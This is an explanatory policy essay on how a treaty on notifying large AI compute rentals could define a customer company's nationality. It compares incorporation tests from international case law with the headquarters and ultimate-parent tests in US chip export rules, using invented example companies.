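# Defining an AI compute customer's nationality for treaty notification

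## Why a notice about rented compute must name the customer's country

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. A company that needs a lot of it can buy chips, or it can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre and use them over a network, often from another country. A treaty could require states to report large rentals to one another or to a common body. Such a report is called a notification, or notice, and does not forbid the rental.

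A notice about rented compute must name the customer's country, but a company's nationality can be defined in several ways. Lawyers may look to where the company is registered, where its managers run it from, or the nationality of its shareholders, of whoever controls it, or of the individuals who ultimately own or control it. These tests all give the same country for a local bakery, but they may give four or five different countries for an AI company with foreign investors and subsidiaries in several places.

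### How computing power crosses a border without the chips

For example, the operator of a data centre in Malaysia imports its chips once, and customs officers can inspect them then. Later, a customer abroad signs a contract, and the operator reserves some chips for a period and provides login credentials. The customer uploads a program and data, uses the chips to train a model (adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour) or run a finished one, and downloads the result.

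Training an AI model can take months on thousands of chips, but the finished model can leave the country over a network, with no shipment after the chips first arrive. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file, which a ten-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under half an hour.

The US government sees the same gap in its own chip controls. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces chip export rules, issued a rule on remote access. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency acted because cloud computing has made it increasingly possible to reach advanced American computing through data centres outside the restricted countries.

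The natural sender of a notice is the host state, meaning the state where the data centre stands, because it has legal power over the operator on its soil. Its notice would have to cover at least:

- the data centre and its operator
- the type and number of chips, the starting date and the length of the rental
- the name of the customer who signed the contract
- the country to which that customer belongs

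The operator can take nearly everything in the notice from its own records, because it has to count chips to allocate them and hours to bill for them. But to determine the customer's country, somebody must apply a rule to the facts the operator has, which are a name, a billing address and perhaps a certificate of registration, or find better ones.

The customer's country can't be left blank either. If the treaty sends each notice to the customer's home state so that it can supervise its own companies, the country entry determines where the notice goes. If notices go to another government, or to a common body that adds up how much compute each country's companies use, the entry determines which country's total increases.

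### What states have agreed so far

No treaty appears to require notices about rented compute today. The evidence is mostly silence, since public accounts of what the United States and China have agreed on AI do not mention reporting compute rentals. The two governments have agreed on little about AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the two presidents met in September 2026, counts only one concrete understanding up to that point, the 2024 statement in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An earlier channel for AI talks, opened in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the US administration changed.

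On the Sunday before the September meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip export controls were not part of those talks. Xi Jinping's visit to the White House then produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not define what would count as an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is also unclear what notifications each side would give the other.

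The American and Chinese governments differ even on what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American text on the dialogue beside the Chinese State Council's, which matches it almost word for word but has "AI" wherever the American text has "SI". Diplomats tolerate larger differences than this, but a clause on the nationality of companies would need much closer agreement on wording.

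The talks progressed in November but came no closer to covering rented compute. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Bessent's preview listed an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgment in command of the technology, and the direct channel for serious incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how that will work.

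Rented compute came up that week as something for Washington to restrict on its own. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters story, quotes Bessent as saying of China's use of chips in overseas data centres that "the remote access has been curtailed". The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

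There are reasons to doubt that this process will produce a notification duty soon. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* is friendlier to dialogue but also warns against treating it as a negotiation over mutual commitments, like an arms control deal. It regards even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines as more than the next phase can deliver. A standing duty to report commercial contracts is lighter than arms control because it limits nobody's AI development, but it is still a mutual commitment, and Brookings would probably consider it unrealistic for now.

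A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a deal between the United States and China would leave major gaps. Malaysia, for example, would not have to notify anyone unless it signed too. Researchers have drafted wider AI treaties, but these drafts are not binding on any state.

### The people behind a rental

Suppose Malaysia has joined such a treaty and a large rental begins. The data centre's operator runs the machines and sends the bill. The compute customer is the person or company that contracts for the capacity, and is often the only party the operator deals with.

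The customer may have a parent company that owns all or most of it, and that parent may have a parent of its own. The company at the top of this chain is the ultimate parent. Its shareholders can be employees, investment funds or other companies with shareholders of their own. There may also be a beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the company, even if the register lists other names.

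The end user, who runs the work on the chips, may be outside this chain of ownership. It may be the customer, a sister company, or an unrelated party that bought the time from the customer the day before. A treaty that refers to "the customer's country" must therefore specify which of these persons it means and which fact determines that person's country, such as place of registration, residence or citizenship, or combine several persons or facts.

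### An invented group of companies

The companies H, O, J and F are invented, and every test of nationality will have to cope with them.

H is a holding company registered in the Cayman Islands and managed from Beijing. Many foreign funds together hold 60% of its shares, and since none holds more than 10%, there must be at least six of them. Staff in China hold another 20%. The founder, a Chinese citizen who lives in Singapore, holds the remaining 20% of the shares but 60% of the votes. (The other holders have 80% of the shares and 40% of the votes between them, so a founder's share carries on average six times the voting power of anybody else's.)

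Three customers with ties to H rent from the same data centre in Malaysia.

| Customer | Registered in | Owners on the share register | Tie to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Singapore | H, 100% | H owns it outright |
| J | Malaysia | local partner 51%, H 49% | H appoints the chief executive and can veto the budget |
| F | Indonesia | a local nominee | H pays for it and uses it |

A nominee holds shares in their own name on behalf of another person. F is a front company, which means it hides who it acts for.

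To the operator, the three customers appear to be Singaporean, Malaysian and Indonesian, and no contract names a Chinese company. J appears to be a domestic customer, so if the treaty covers only rentals to foreign customers, an official who goes by the place of registration will never review J's file.

H itself is just as hard to assign to a country. It is registered in the Cayman Islands and managed from China. Foreign funds, perhaps from half a dozen countries, own most of its shares. The person with most of the votes has a Chinese passport and lives in Singapore. This structure can be legitimate. Companies commonly use Cayman holding companies to raise money from foreign investors, and founders often keep extra votes so that those investors can't remove them.

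### What a wrong answer costs

The right answer depends on what the notice is for. If the notice is meant to show other governments who can train large models, it should identify who decides what the chips run, which for O is presumably H's management in Beijing. A notice could also be meant to let a home state supervise its own companies, in which case the relevant government is the one whose orders the company must obey. For O, that could be Singapore, where it is registered, or China, where its parent's managers work. Notifying only Singapore about O would fail the first purpose and only partly serve the second.

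Once its purpose is set, a notification system can fail by not sending a needed notice, sending an unnecessary one, or sending one to the wrong state. These errors have different consequences from errors in enforcing a ban. The difference matters because much of the available law on the nationality of compute customers comes from US chip rules, which exist to restrict access.

If the host state mistakes J, a Chinese-controlled company, for an ordinary local one, it will report nothing. Under a ban on Chinese-controlled customers, the same mistake would give J computing power that the ban was meant to deny it, and nobody can undo a finished training run. Under a notification duty, the mistake causes a loss of information, part of which can be recovered. Once the host state learns who directs J, it can send the notice late, with the operator's billing records attached. A late notice is much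 less useful, though, if the point was to give warning before a model existed.

Suppose a host state wrongly reports a Malaysian start-up to Beijing as Chinese because it has one small Chinese investor. Under a ban, the same mistake would lose the start-up its contract and possibly its business. Under a notification duty, it keeps the contract, but a foreign government learns how much compute it buys and when, which a competitor would pay to know. One such error does fairly little harm, but thousands would make the important notices hard to find.

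A notice sent to the wrong state causes both harms. If O's rental should have been reported to China but the notice went to Singapore, China would not be informed and Singapore would receive commercial details it had no claim to. The file would also look complete, so nobody would have a reason to reopen it. In that respect, naming the wrong country is worse than leaving the field blank. This error has no real counterpart under a ban aimed at a single country. Officials enforcing a ban on China need to know whether O is Chinese, and if they wrongly conclude that it isn't, it makes no difference whether they record it as Singaporean or Indonesian.

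A notification duty can use a broader definition of nationality than a ban can, because a customer wrongly flagged loses some privacy but keeps its contract. The definition can even assign a customer two nationalities, with one notice going to Singapore and another to China. Finding only that a customer is "not Chinese" would be enough to clear it under a ban on Chinese customers, but the host state would still not know which country to notify.

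### Lawful structuring and concealment

A nationality test can miss H's role in a rental even when every fact is disclosed. O's share register names H as sole owner, and O would confirm this to anyone who asked. A test that looks only at the place of registration would still classify O as Singaporean, because it ignores ownership. This is lawful structuring, and H may have set O up for tax reasons, or to hire engineers in Singapore, with no thought of any treaty. Inspectors would find only what the register already shows, so only a different test would change the result.

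F is misclassified for another reason, at least if the treaty defines nationality by ownership or control. That test would identify H if the host state knew who pays F's bills and who uses its compute. The host state doesn't know because a nominee's name conceals H. Rewording the definition would not fix this. The host state needs evidence, such as bank records or the operator's logs of who connects to the machines, and penalties for customers who lie.

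The same company can fall under either heading, depending on the test. If the treaty determines nationality by registration alone, nothing F conceals affects the answer. F is an Indonesian company and would remain one even if the nominee disclosed everything.

If a nationality test uses only a few facts, all on a public register, customers will find it hard to lie about those facts but easy to structure their companies to get around the test. Adding ownership, control and beneficial ownership to the test would cover O and J, but the operator cannot see these facts in its own records, and H has some power to hide them. A treaty drafter who closes the gap that O uses should therefore expect more customers to be structured like F.

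## The country where the customer is incorporated

Under the incorporation test, a company's nationality depends only on the state under whose law it is registered. To apply the test to O, a Malaysian official would take the company's name and registration number from the rental contract, find its entry in Singapore's company register, check that the company still exists, and write "Singapore" in the notice. The official would not have to ask O any questions.

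The best argument for this test is that even two governments that distrust each other would get the same answer. Both can usually consult the register, which points to one country, and neither has much room to interpret the entry. The answer also seldom changes. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, said in a 2006 commentary that a company can normally change nationality only by reincorporating in another state, which makes it a new legal person. A customer that did this during a rental would presumably need a new contract, so the operator would find out.

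Incorporation does not always tie a company to a single country. In a debate at the International Law Commission, one speaker pointed out that companies not infrequently form in one state and have their registered office in another. A treaty would have to specify which of the two determines nationality. The law of formation is probably the better choice, since the Commission's commentary accepts that a registered office may be "a mere sham".

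### A Canadian company with Belgian shareholders

The classic case on company nationality, Barcelona Traction, is about who may bring a claim for a company rather than who should receive a notice about it. Barcelona Traction was a holding company that its founders registered in Toronto in 1911. By the start of the Spanish Civil War in 1936, its subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity. The company stopped paying interest on its bonds during the war, and the Spanish authorities later refused it the foreign currency it needed to resume payments on its sterling bonds. In February 1948, three Spaniards who had recently acquired some of these bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, and the court did so three days later. In 1952, a newly formed company bought the subsidiaries at auction and took over the whole business in Spain.

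Canada protested on the company's behalf for several years and then stopped. Belgium went to court instead, arguing that Belgians owned 88% of the shares. It relied on diplomatic protection, a state's right to bring a claim against another state for harm to its own nationals.

In *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), the International Court of Justice rejected Belgium's claim against Spain on behalf of the company's Belgian shareholders. The vote was fifteen to one, with twelve of the fifteen relying on the reasons in the judgment. Under the traditional rule, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose law it was formed and where it has its registered office, in this case Canada. Belgium argued that the shareholders were the reality behind the company, but the court held that a company and its shareholders are separate persons with separate rights.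 A shareholder has a right to a declared dividend, for example, or to a vote at the general meeting, but Belgium had not based its claim on any such right. Spain's alleged wrongs were against the company, and the shareholders' losses did not give Belgium a claim.

The case shows how much trouble the incorporation test can save. Belgium and Spain agreed that the company was Canadian, but they disagreed about who its shareholders were. American nominees and a trustee had held many of the shares for a time, and Spain argued that they were the true shareholders.

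The Barcelona Traction judgment is weaker support for treating a mailbox company as a national of the place where it is registered. The International Court of Justice noted that some states protect a company incorporated under their law only if its management or centre of control is also in their territory, or if their nationals own a large part of its shares. It found that no such test of "genuine connection" had won general acceptance. But it also listed Barcelona Traction's many ties to Canada, including more than 50 years under Canadian law, accounts and share registers kept there, and many years of board meetings there. H, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and has its managers in Beijing, may have no such ties to the Cayman Islands.

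The judges also worried that every state with a shareholder might bring its own claim, because they saw no fair way to let the owner of 90% of a company ask a government for help while refusing the owner of 1%. This worry applies only partly to notification. Competing claims could upset a settlement that Spain had already reached with Canada, whereas Malaysia could send the same notice to two capitals with little extra work. But Malaysia would still have to keep track of changing shareholders, which the incorporation test makes unnecessary.

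Another of the court's arguments does not apply to compute customers at all. People who set up a company abroad usually do so for tax or other advantages, and the court thought it fair that they then depend on a foreign government's willingness to protect them. A company that may need a government's help therefore has some reason to register where it can expect that help. A compute customer that wants to avoid attention has the opposite incentive, because it loses nothing it wants by registering in a state that will never read the notice.

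The court did accept that international law can, in special circumstances, "lift the corporate veil", or look past a company to the people behind it. National courts sometimes do this, for instance to stop fraud or the evasion of legal duties. Lifting the veil might eventually help against F, if somebody discovered the arrangement, but it would do little about O, which has deceived nobody.

### A Lithuanian company with Ukrainian owners

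Arbitrators in investment treaty disputes may read an incorporation test literally once states have agreed to one. The International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) hosts arbitration between states and foreign investors under a 1965 convention. Article 25(2)(b) lets a company bring a case if, on the date of consent to arbitration, it had the nationality of a member state other than the one it is suing. A company with the nationality of the state it is suing can also bring a case if foreigners control it and the parties have agreed to treat it as foreign for that reason. The drafters added this provision because host states often make foreign investors work through a local company. The convention does not define a company's nationality, so arbitrators have looked for a definition in the treaties between individual states.

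The April 2004 ICSID decision in *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* tested how far such a definition can go. Tokios Tokelės, a printing and publishing business from Vilnius, was founded as a cooperative in 1989 and became a joint-stock company in 1991. It set up a Ukrainian subsidiary in 1994 and said it had invested more than $6.5 million in it by 2002. In January 2002 it published a book that portrayed the Ukrainian opposition politician Yulia Tymoshenko favourably. The company alleged that the Ukrainian authorities retaliated with invasive tax investigations, court actions and seizures of documents. Ukraine objected that the case did not belong in international arbitration because Ukrainians owned 99% of the company and made up two-thirds of its management.

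Two of the three arbitrators decided that the company was Lithuanian. The investment treaty between Lithuania and Ukraine covered "any entity established in the territory of the Republic of Lithuania" in line with its laws, and the majority found it sufficient that the city of Vilnius had registered the company. They pointed out that the treaty applied a control test only to companies from third countries. If Lithuania and Ukraine had wanted to apply that test to each other's companies, they could have written it into the relevant clause. Other treaties let a state refuse protection to foreign-controlled companies with no real business where they are registered, and the majority treated the absence of such a clause here as a deliberate choice.

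The majority also declined to lift the corporate veil. The company had never hidden its nationality, and its founders had set it up years before the treaty took effect, so they could not have done it to gain access to arbitration. The majority even saw it as a benefit that their reading let investors structure their investments to gain the treaty's protection. In a notification treaty this would be a drawback, because customers could likewise structure their companies to avoid a notice.

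The presiding arbitrator, Prosper Weil, disagreed with both of his colleagues and argued in his *Dissenting Opinion* that the 1965 convention sets outer limits that two states cannot widen by defining nationality generously. The convention exists for international investment, and he saw this case as Ukrainians investing Ukrainian capital in Ukraine through a Lithuanian company. He read the rule on locally registered, foreign-controlled companies as a sign that economic reality should prevail over legal form, and he thought the same should hold for foreign-registered companies under local control. Weil accused nobody of fraud and did not want arbitrators to search for a hidden investor in every case, but he thought this case was clear.

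Weil put economic reality ahead of legal form, which would suit a treaty meant to show who is using compute, but his colleagues outvoted him, and a later tribunal could easily side with them. Drafters who define a customer's country as where it is "established" should expect arbitrators to consider only where the company is registered, even if foreigners own 99% of it.

### The exception in draft Article 9

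The International Law Commission tried to deal with mailbox companies in Article 9 of its *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection* (2006). The article starts from the state of incorporation, but a company belongs to a different state if all of these conditions hold:

- Nationals of another state or states control the company.
- The company has no substantial business activities in the state of incorporation.
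- The seat of management and the financial control of the company are both in another state.

That other state is then the company's only state of nationality. If the managers sit in one foreign country and financial control lies in a second, the company keeps the nationality of the state where it is incorporated. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state with only a tenuous link to a company will seldom be willing to protect it, and it would be wrong to give such a state the sole right to do so. Enabulele and Ewere (2013) argue against the exception in *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection* and defend the rule from *Barcelona Traction*, which they read as making incorporation alone decisive.

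H shows how narrow the exception is. Its founder, a Chinese citizen, has 60% of the votes, so a foreign national controls it. It presumably does no real business in the Cayman Islands, and its managers work in Beijing. The result then depends on where its financial control is. If that is where executives decide on budgets and borrowing, it is probably Beijing, and H is Chinese. If it is where the dominant shareholder lives, it is Singapore, and H remains a Cayman company because its management and financial control are in different countries. The commentary does not specify which meaning is right.

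O could escape the exception more simply. With an office and a team of engineers in Singapore, it might well have "substantial business activities" there, and the commentary sets no minimum. J would find it even easier because it rents the chips in the country where it is registered, and the rental itself might count as substantial business there.

### How far registration departs from the business

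These examples would matter little if companies such as H were rare. Official statistics on foreign investment usually assign a share or bond to the country where its issuer is registered. *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows* (Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger, 2021) measured a closely related gap by reassigning securities issued in tax havens to the country of the issuer's ultimate parent.

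They combined seven commercial data sources to link the issuers of 26 million stocks and bonds to their parents, with rules for settling disagreements between sources. They then examined the holdings of 61,000 investment funds, worth $32 trillion in December 2017, to estimate what share of each country's investments in a given tax haven really belonged to parents elsewhere. Finally, they applied these shares to the official totals:

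$$q^N_k=\sum_i \omega_{i,k}\,q^R_i$$

Here $q^R_i$ is the official value of an investor country's holdings in companies registered in country $i$, $\omega_{i,k}$ is the share of those holdings in companies whose ultimate parent is in country $k$, and $q^N_k$ is the corrected value for country $k$. For example, official data showed that American investors held $80 billion in corporate bonds from the Cayman Islands. The researchers traced 33% of such holdings to Chinese parents, so they reassigned about $26 billion from the Cayman Islands to China.

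The corrections for China were very large:

| Holdings in China, 2017 | By place of registration | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| US holdings of shares | $154 billion | $696 billion |
| US holdings of corporate bonds | $3 billion | $48 billion |
| Euro-area holdings of shares | $96 billion | $323 billion |
| Euro-area holdings of bonds | $19 billion | $97 billion |

An official judging just by place of registration would have counted only about 22% of the American money in Chinese shares as invested in China. Much of the rest was in shell companies that Chinese groups use to raise foreign capital despite China's limits on foreign ownership in key industries. Alibaba, Baidu, JD.com and Tencent all use such shells in the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands or Hong Kong.

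A host state could not solve the problem by treating registration in any of a list of tax havens as suspicious. Coppola and colleagues reassigned more than 90% of the securities issued by Cayman companies, so a Cayman registration is almost no evidence of where a business is based. For Hong Kong, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore, they reassigned between 33% and 72%, because many issuers registered there are also based there. A host state could therefore easily take O's Singapore registration at face value.

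The gap seems to have grown after 2017. A later estimate from the same research project put American and European holdings in the offshore vehicles of Chinese companies at $1.4 trillion at the end of 2020 (Treasury & Risk, 2023). The four corrections in the table add up to about $0.9 trillion, although the later estimate may cover more European countries. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues found in *China in Tax Havens* (2023) that Chinese firms accounted for more than half of the equity issued in tax havens and around a fifth of the corporate bonds outstanding there. Their column *China's Growing Presence in Tax Havens* (2023) puts the Chinese share of offshore equities at over 60% by 2020.

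These figures don't measure compute rentals directly. They are weighted by money, so a few giant groups dominate them, and they leave out private companies with no traded securities, which would include many AI start-ups. They also compare registration with the location of the ultimate parent, which is only one possible definition of nationality. Still, large listed technology groups are plausible customers for very large rentals, and Chinese groups of this kind often have an offshore parent.

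### What Malaysia would report about O, J and F

The incorporation test gives a quick answer for each of the three customers:

| Customer | Country under the test | Malaysia notifies |
|---|---|---|
| O | Singapore | Singapore |
| J | Malaysia | nobody |
| F | Indonesia | Indonesia |

China would receive no notice about any of them, and neither Singapore nor Indonesia would learn from its notice that H was involved. It wouldn't help much if H signed a contract in its own name, because the test would then point to the Cayman Islands, a British overseas territory and not a state. The treaty would also have to specify whether the notice goes to the local government or to London.

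J is the worst case because its rental produces no notice at all if the treaty covers only foreign customers. Rentals by O and F at least produce a notice with a company name, and an official in Singapore could look up O's shareholder and ask questions. H could get the same result as J without a local partner, unless Malaysian law requires one, by registering a wholly owned company in Malaysia and renting through it. Any foreign customer could do the same in any host state, so if a treaty relied on incorporation alone, its notices would mostly cover customers that hadn't set up a local company.

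The treaty could require notices about all large rentals, including domestic ones. J would then appear in the system, but still as a Malaysian company. Host states would also have to tell foreign governments how much compute their own firms use, which many would resist. The drafters could instead treat J as foreign, following the ICSID convention's approach to local companies under foreign control. They would have to drop the convention's requirement that the parties agree to this treatment, since J would have little reason to consent. An official would then have to decide whether H, as a minority shareholder, controls J, and J's registration in Malaysia would not settle that.

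## The headquarters and ultimate-parent test in US chip rules

US chip rules identify Chinese companies by their headquarters, so a company cannot avoid the rules just by registering abroad. The test covers any company "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in," a listed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to recipients of AI chips in 2023 and extended it to data centre customers in November 2026. The test is probably the closest current law comes to defining a compute customer's nationality.

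The listed countries are those in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and Russia. The chip rules add Macau by name. Hong Kong counts as part of China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The first half of the phrase covers the company itself. If H opened a Singapore office without forming a new company there, the office would be part of H, whose managers work in Beijing. The second half covers foreign subsidiaries, which are separate companies that a parent controls. O is registered in Singapore and may have its own managers there, so its headquarters could well be in Singapore. It still counts as Chinese because H is its ultimate parent.

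### From 2023 to the guidance of May 2026

BIS introduced the licence duty in an October 2023 rule that took effect on 17 November. Earlier chip controls had depended mainly on where a shipment was going. A supplier that needed a licence to send chips to H in Beijing could often send the same chips to O in Singapore without one. BIS said it did not want companies from countries of concern to get chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. It later extended its limits on licence exceptions (standing permissions to export without applying for a licence) to such companies "wherever located".

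BIS's rules covered more than chip purchases. Its October 2024 rule, *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, mentions worldwide licence requirements for certain activities carried out "on behalf of" companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. A supplier therefore already had to consider who would benefit from a transaction as well as who had signed for it.

In January 2025, BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It moved the 2023 duty for the most advanced chips into a different part of the regulations, where the duty became part of a worldwide licence requirement. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements. Exporters could reasonably wonder whether the 2023 duty still applied, since it was now in the same paragraph as those requirements.

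BIS settled the question in writing a year later. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, explains that the duty still applied everywhere outside the United States. The duty was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, so BIS's decision not to enforce that rule affected only chips for companies the duty did not cover. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

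Treaty drafters could avoid this kind of doubt by defining the customer's country in a separate article. If the definition is part of a reporting duty that the parties later suspend, other articles that rely on the definition may become uncertain too.

### "Parent" and "ultimate parent"

BIS has not always worded the parent-company test the same way. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on selling some chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. The preamble to that rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), twice describes companies outside China that "have a parent company headquartered in" Macau or a D:5 country. The regulation itself uses the narrower term "ultimate parent company", which should prevail because the regulation is the binding part.

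The difference matters for corporate groups with several layers. Suppose an American company owns a Shanghai company, which owns a Vietnamese company headquartered in Vietnam. The preamble, as worded, would cover the Vietnamese company because its parent is headquartered in China, but the regulation would not because the company's ultimate parent is American.

H could use the same difference to take O outside the test. Suppose the founder moves the shares in H into a personal holding company, P, and runs P from home in Singapore. P now has 60% of H's votes, so it is the ultimate parent of both H and O. H still counts as Chinese because its headquarters is in Beijing, but O does not, at least on a literal reading, because neither O nor P is headquartered in China. An official could argue that the people in Beijing really run P, or that O is renting the compute for H, but would need evidence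 for either claim.

The phrase tests only the companies at the bottom and top of a chain. This works well against a group that adds layers in the middle, since H would still be O's ultimate parent even with ten shell companies between them, but it works badly against a group that adds one company at the top.

A notification treaty could close this gap by applying the test to every parent in the chain. The drawback would be some extra notices, such as one to Beijing about the American group's Vietnamese company. The American group would surely object to telling Beijing how much compute it rents.

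The January rule also contains something close to a notification duty. An exporter that wants BIS to consider a sale to China case by case must supply a list of the chips' intended remote end users that are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or that have an ultimate parent headquartered in one of those places. The exporter has to get the names from the buyer or from another party to the deal that knows them.

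Unlike a treaty notice, this list goes from an exporter to its own government as part of a licence application. But BIS asked about end users as well as the buyer, and it added physical location to the two headquarters tests. An engineer who logs in from Shanghai may therefore belong on the list even if the employer and its parent are both American.

Another clause of the January rule covers control as well as headquarters. It requires an independent laboratory to test the chips before they leave the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and must not be "otherwise under the control of" a company that meets the D:5 or Macau test. BIS was evidently able to write a control test, but it left that test out of the clause on who needs a licence. The majority in *Tokios Tokelės* treated a similar omission as deliberate, and a court could reason the same way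 about J.

### Customers of data centres

In 2009 and again in 2014, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that advice, a Malaysian data centre could rent time on its chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them without a licence. Morrison Foerster finds that the November 2026 rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier rentals.

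BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim final rule published on 19 November, brought these customers under the headquarters test. A supplier now needs a licence for covered chips if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of compute to, or for, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in D:5 or Macau. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer it when a supplier deliberately ignores facts available to it.

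The rule sets the threshold at more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

$$\text{TPP}=\text{trillions of operations per second}\times\text{bits per number}$$

Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It would therefore take about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers, to reach the threshold of 12 million TPP. This is consistent with the January rule, in which BIS places the H200 below 21,000 TPP. Even at that ceiling, it would take 572 chips to pass the threshold.

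Suppose O rents 500 H200s in the Malaysian data centre, totalling 7.9 million TPP, and J rents 300, totalling 4.7 million. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as an aggregate for "companies" with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent, which suggests that rentals by different customers count together. On that reading, if both customers are Chinese, the total is 12.7 million and the supplier needs a licence. If J counts as Malaysian, the total is 7.9 million and the supplier doesn't need a licence under this rule. A mistake about J's nationality would also change what the rule requires for O.

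The same would happen in a notification treaty with a threshold. If the treaty counts each customer separately, a group can split a rental between subsidiaries and keep each one below the threshold. If it counts by group, someone has to decide which customers belong to the same group before determining whether there is anything to report.

BIS's threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share resources and work as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over two linked sites.

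The words "to or for" extend the rule beyond the company that signs the contract. For example, F rents compute that H uses. If the supplier knows this, the data centre is providing compute for a company headquartered in Beijing, whoever owns F. The same words could cover J when it does work for H, but probably not when it trains a model for its own business, even though H would share in the profits.

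The word "for" shifts the headquarters test from the customer to the company that receives the benefit, so it does not really define anyone's nationality. A treaty could do the same, but the operator would need to know what the customer does with its compute, which is harder to find out than who owns the customer.

The rule also applies after the chips have arrived. If a data centre has no Chinese customers at first and later starts providing one with compute above the threshold, the owner, operator or other party making the transfer will then need a licence, even if it had no role in the original export. Operators that already served such customers before 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS therefore expects somebody to check a customer's headquarters again when the use of the chips changes, and a notification system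 would need similar repeat checks.

### When a company wants to count as American

The November rule also uses headquarters to grant an exemption. BIS now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the shipments are reported. Morrison Foerster says the supplier must do this reporting, which is monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

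In *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, Garekar (2026) expects a two-tier market as a result. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could bring chips into their Singapore data centres without this licence, while Singaporean and other non-US operators would have to apply for one. Singapore's government responded that it was looking for ways to give Singapore companies trusted access.

The two parts of the rule give companies opposite incentives about disclosure. A company that would lose compute by counting as Chinese has no reason to volunteer its group structure, while one that gains chips by counting as American will readily provide its accounts and head office address. In the second case, the government can leave it to the company to prove its nationality. A treaty could likewise reward customers for proof, for example by requiring less frequent reports once they have documented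 their ultimate parent.

Companies may also restructure to qualify for a benefit. A Malaysian operator could qualify by selling itself to an American buyer or by moving its headquarters to the United States. BIS might welcome either change, since both would bring the operator closer to American regulators. In a notification system, however, restructuring to get chips would also change which government is notified when the operator rents compute from others.

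Some companies count as both American and Chinese. Suppose H sets up a subsidiary headquartered in California, which orders chips for a data centre in Malaysia. The subsidiary counts as American because of its headquarters, so the exemption applies. It also counts as Chinese because H is its ultimate parent. The exemption removes only the licence requirement for the five countries, so the supplier would still need a licence under the rules for Chinese groups.

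That outcome suits a government that wants to restrict China, since any one Chinese link is enough. A notification treaty that used the same phrase would assign the company to two countries without establishing which takes priority. Malaysia could notify both, but a treaty that also adds up each country's compute would need a further rule to avoid counting the same chips twice.

### Due diligence about owners

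The licence requirement in the November rule depends on headquarters, but the rule's summary describes a wider check. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must check each customer for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by "persons in" D:5 or Macau. A 5% shareholder in Shanghai fits that description, but such a small stake is weak evidence of where a company has its headquarters.

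One way to reconcile the two is to treat ownership as a clue. An operator that finds a large Chinese shareholder has a reason to ask who is at the top of the group. Garekar seems to read the rule this way, because she expects data centres to audit ownership to check that clients are not shell companies or subsidiaries controlled by parents in the listed countries. Lawyers had given similar advice before the November rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), a note on the May guidance, told exporters to analyse beneficial ownership to find headquarters in D:5 or Macau.

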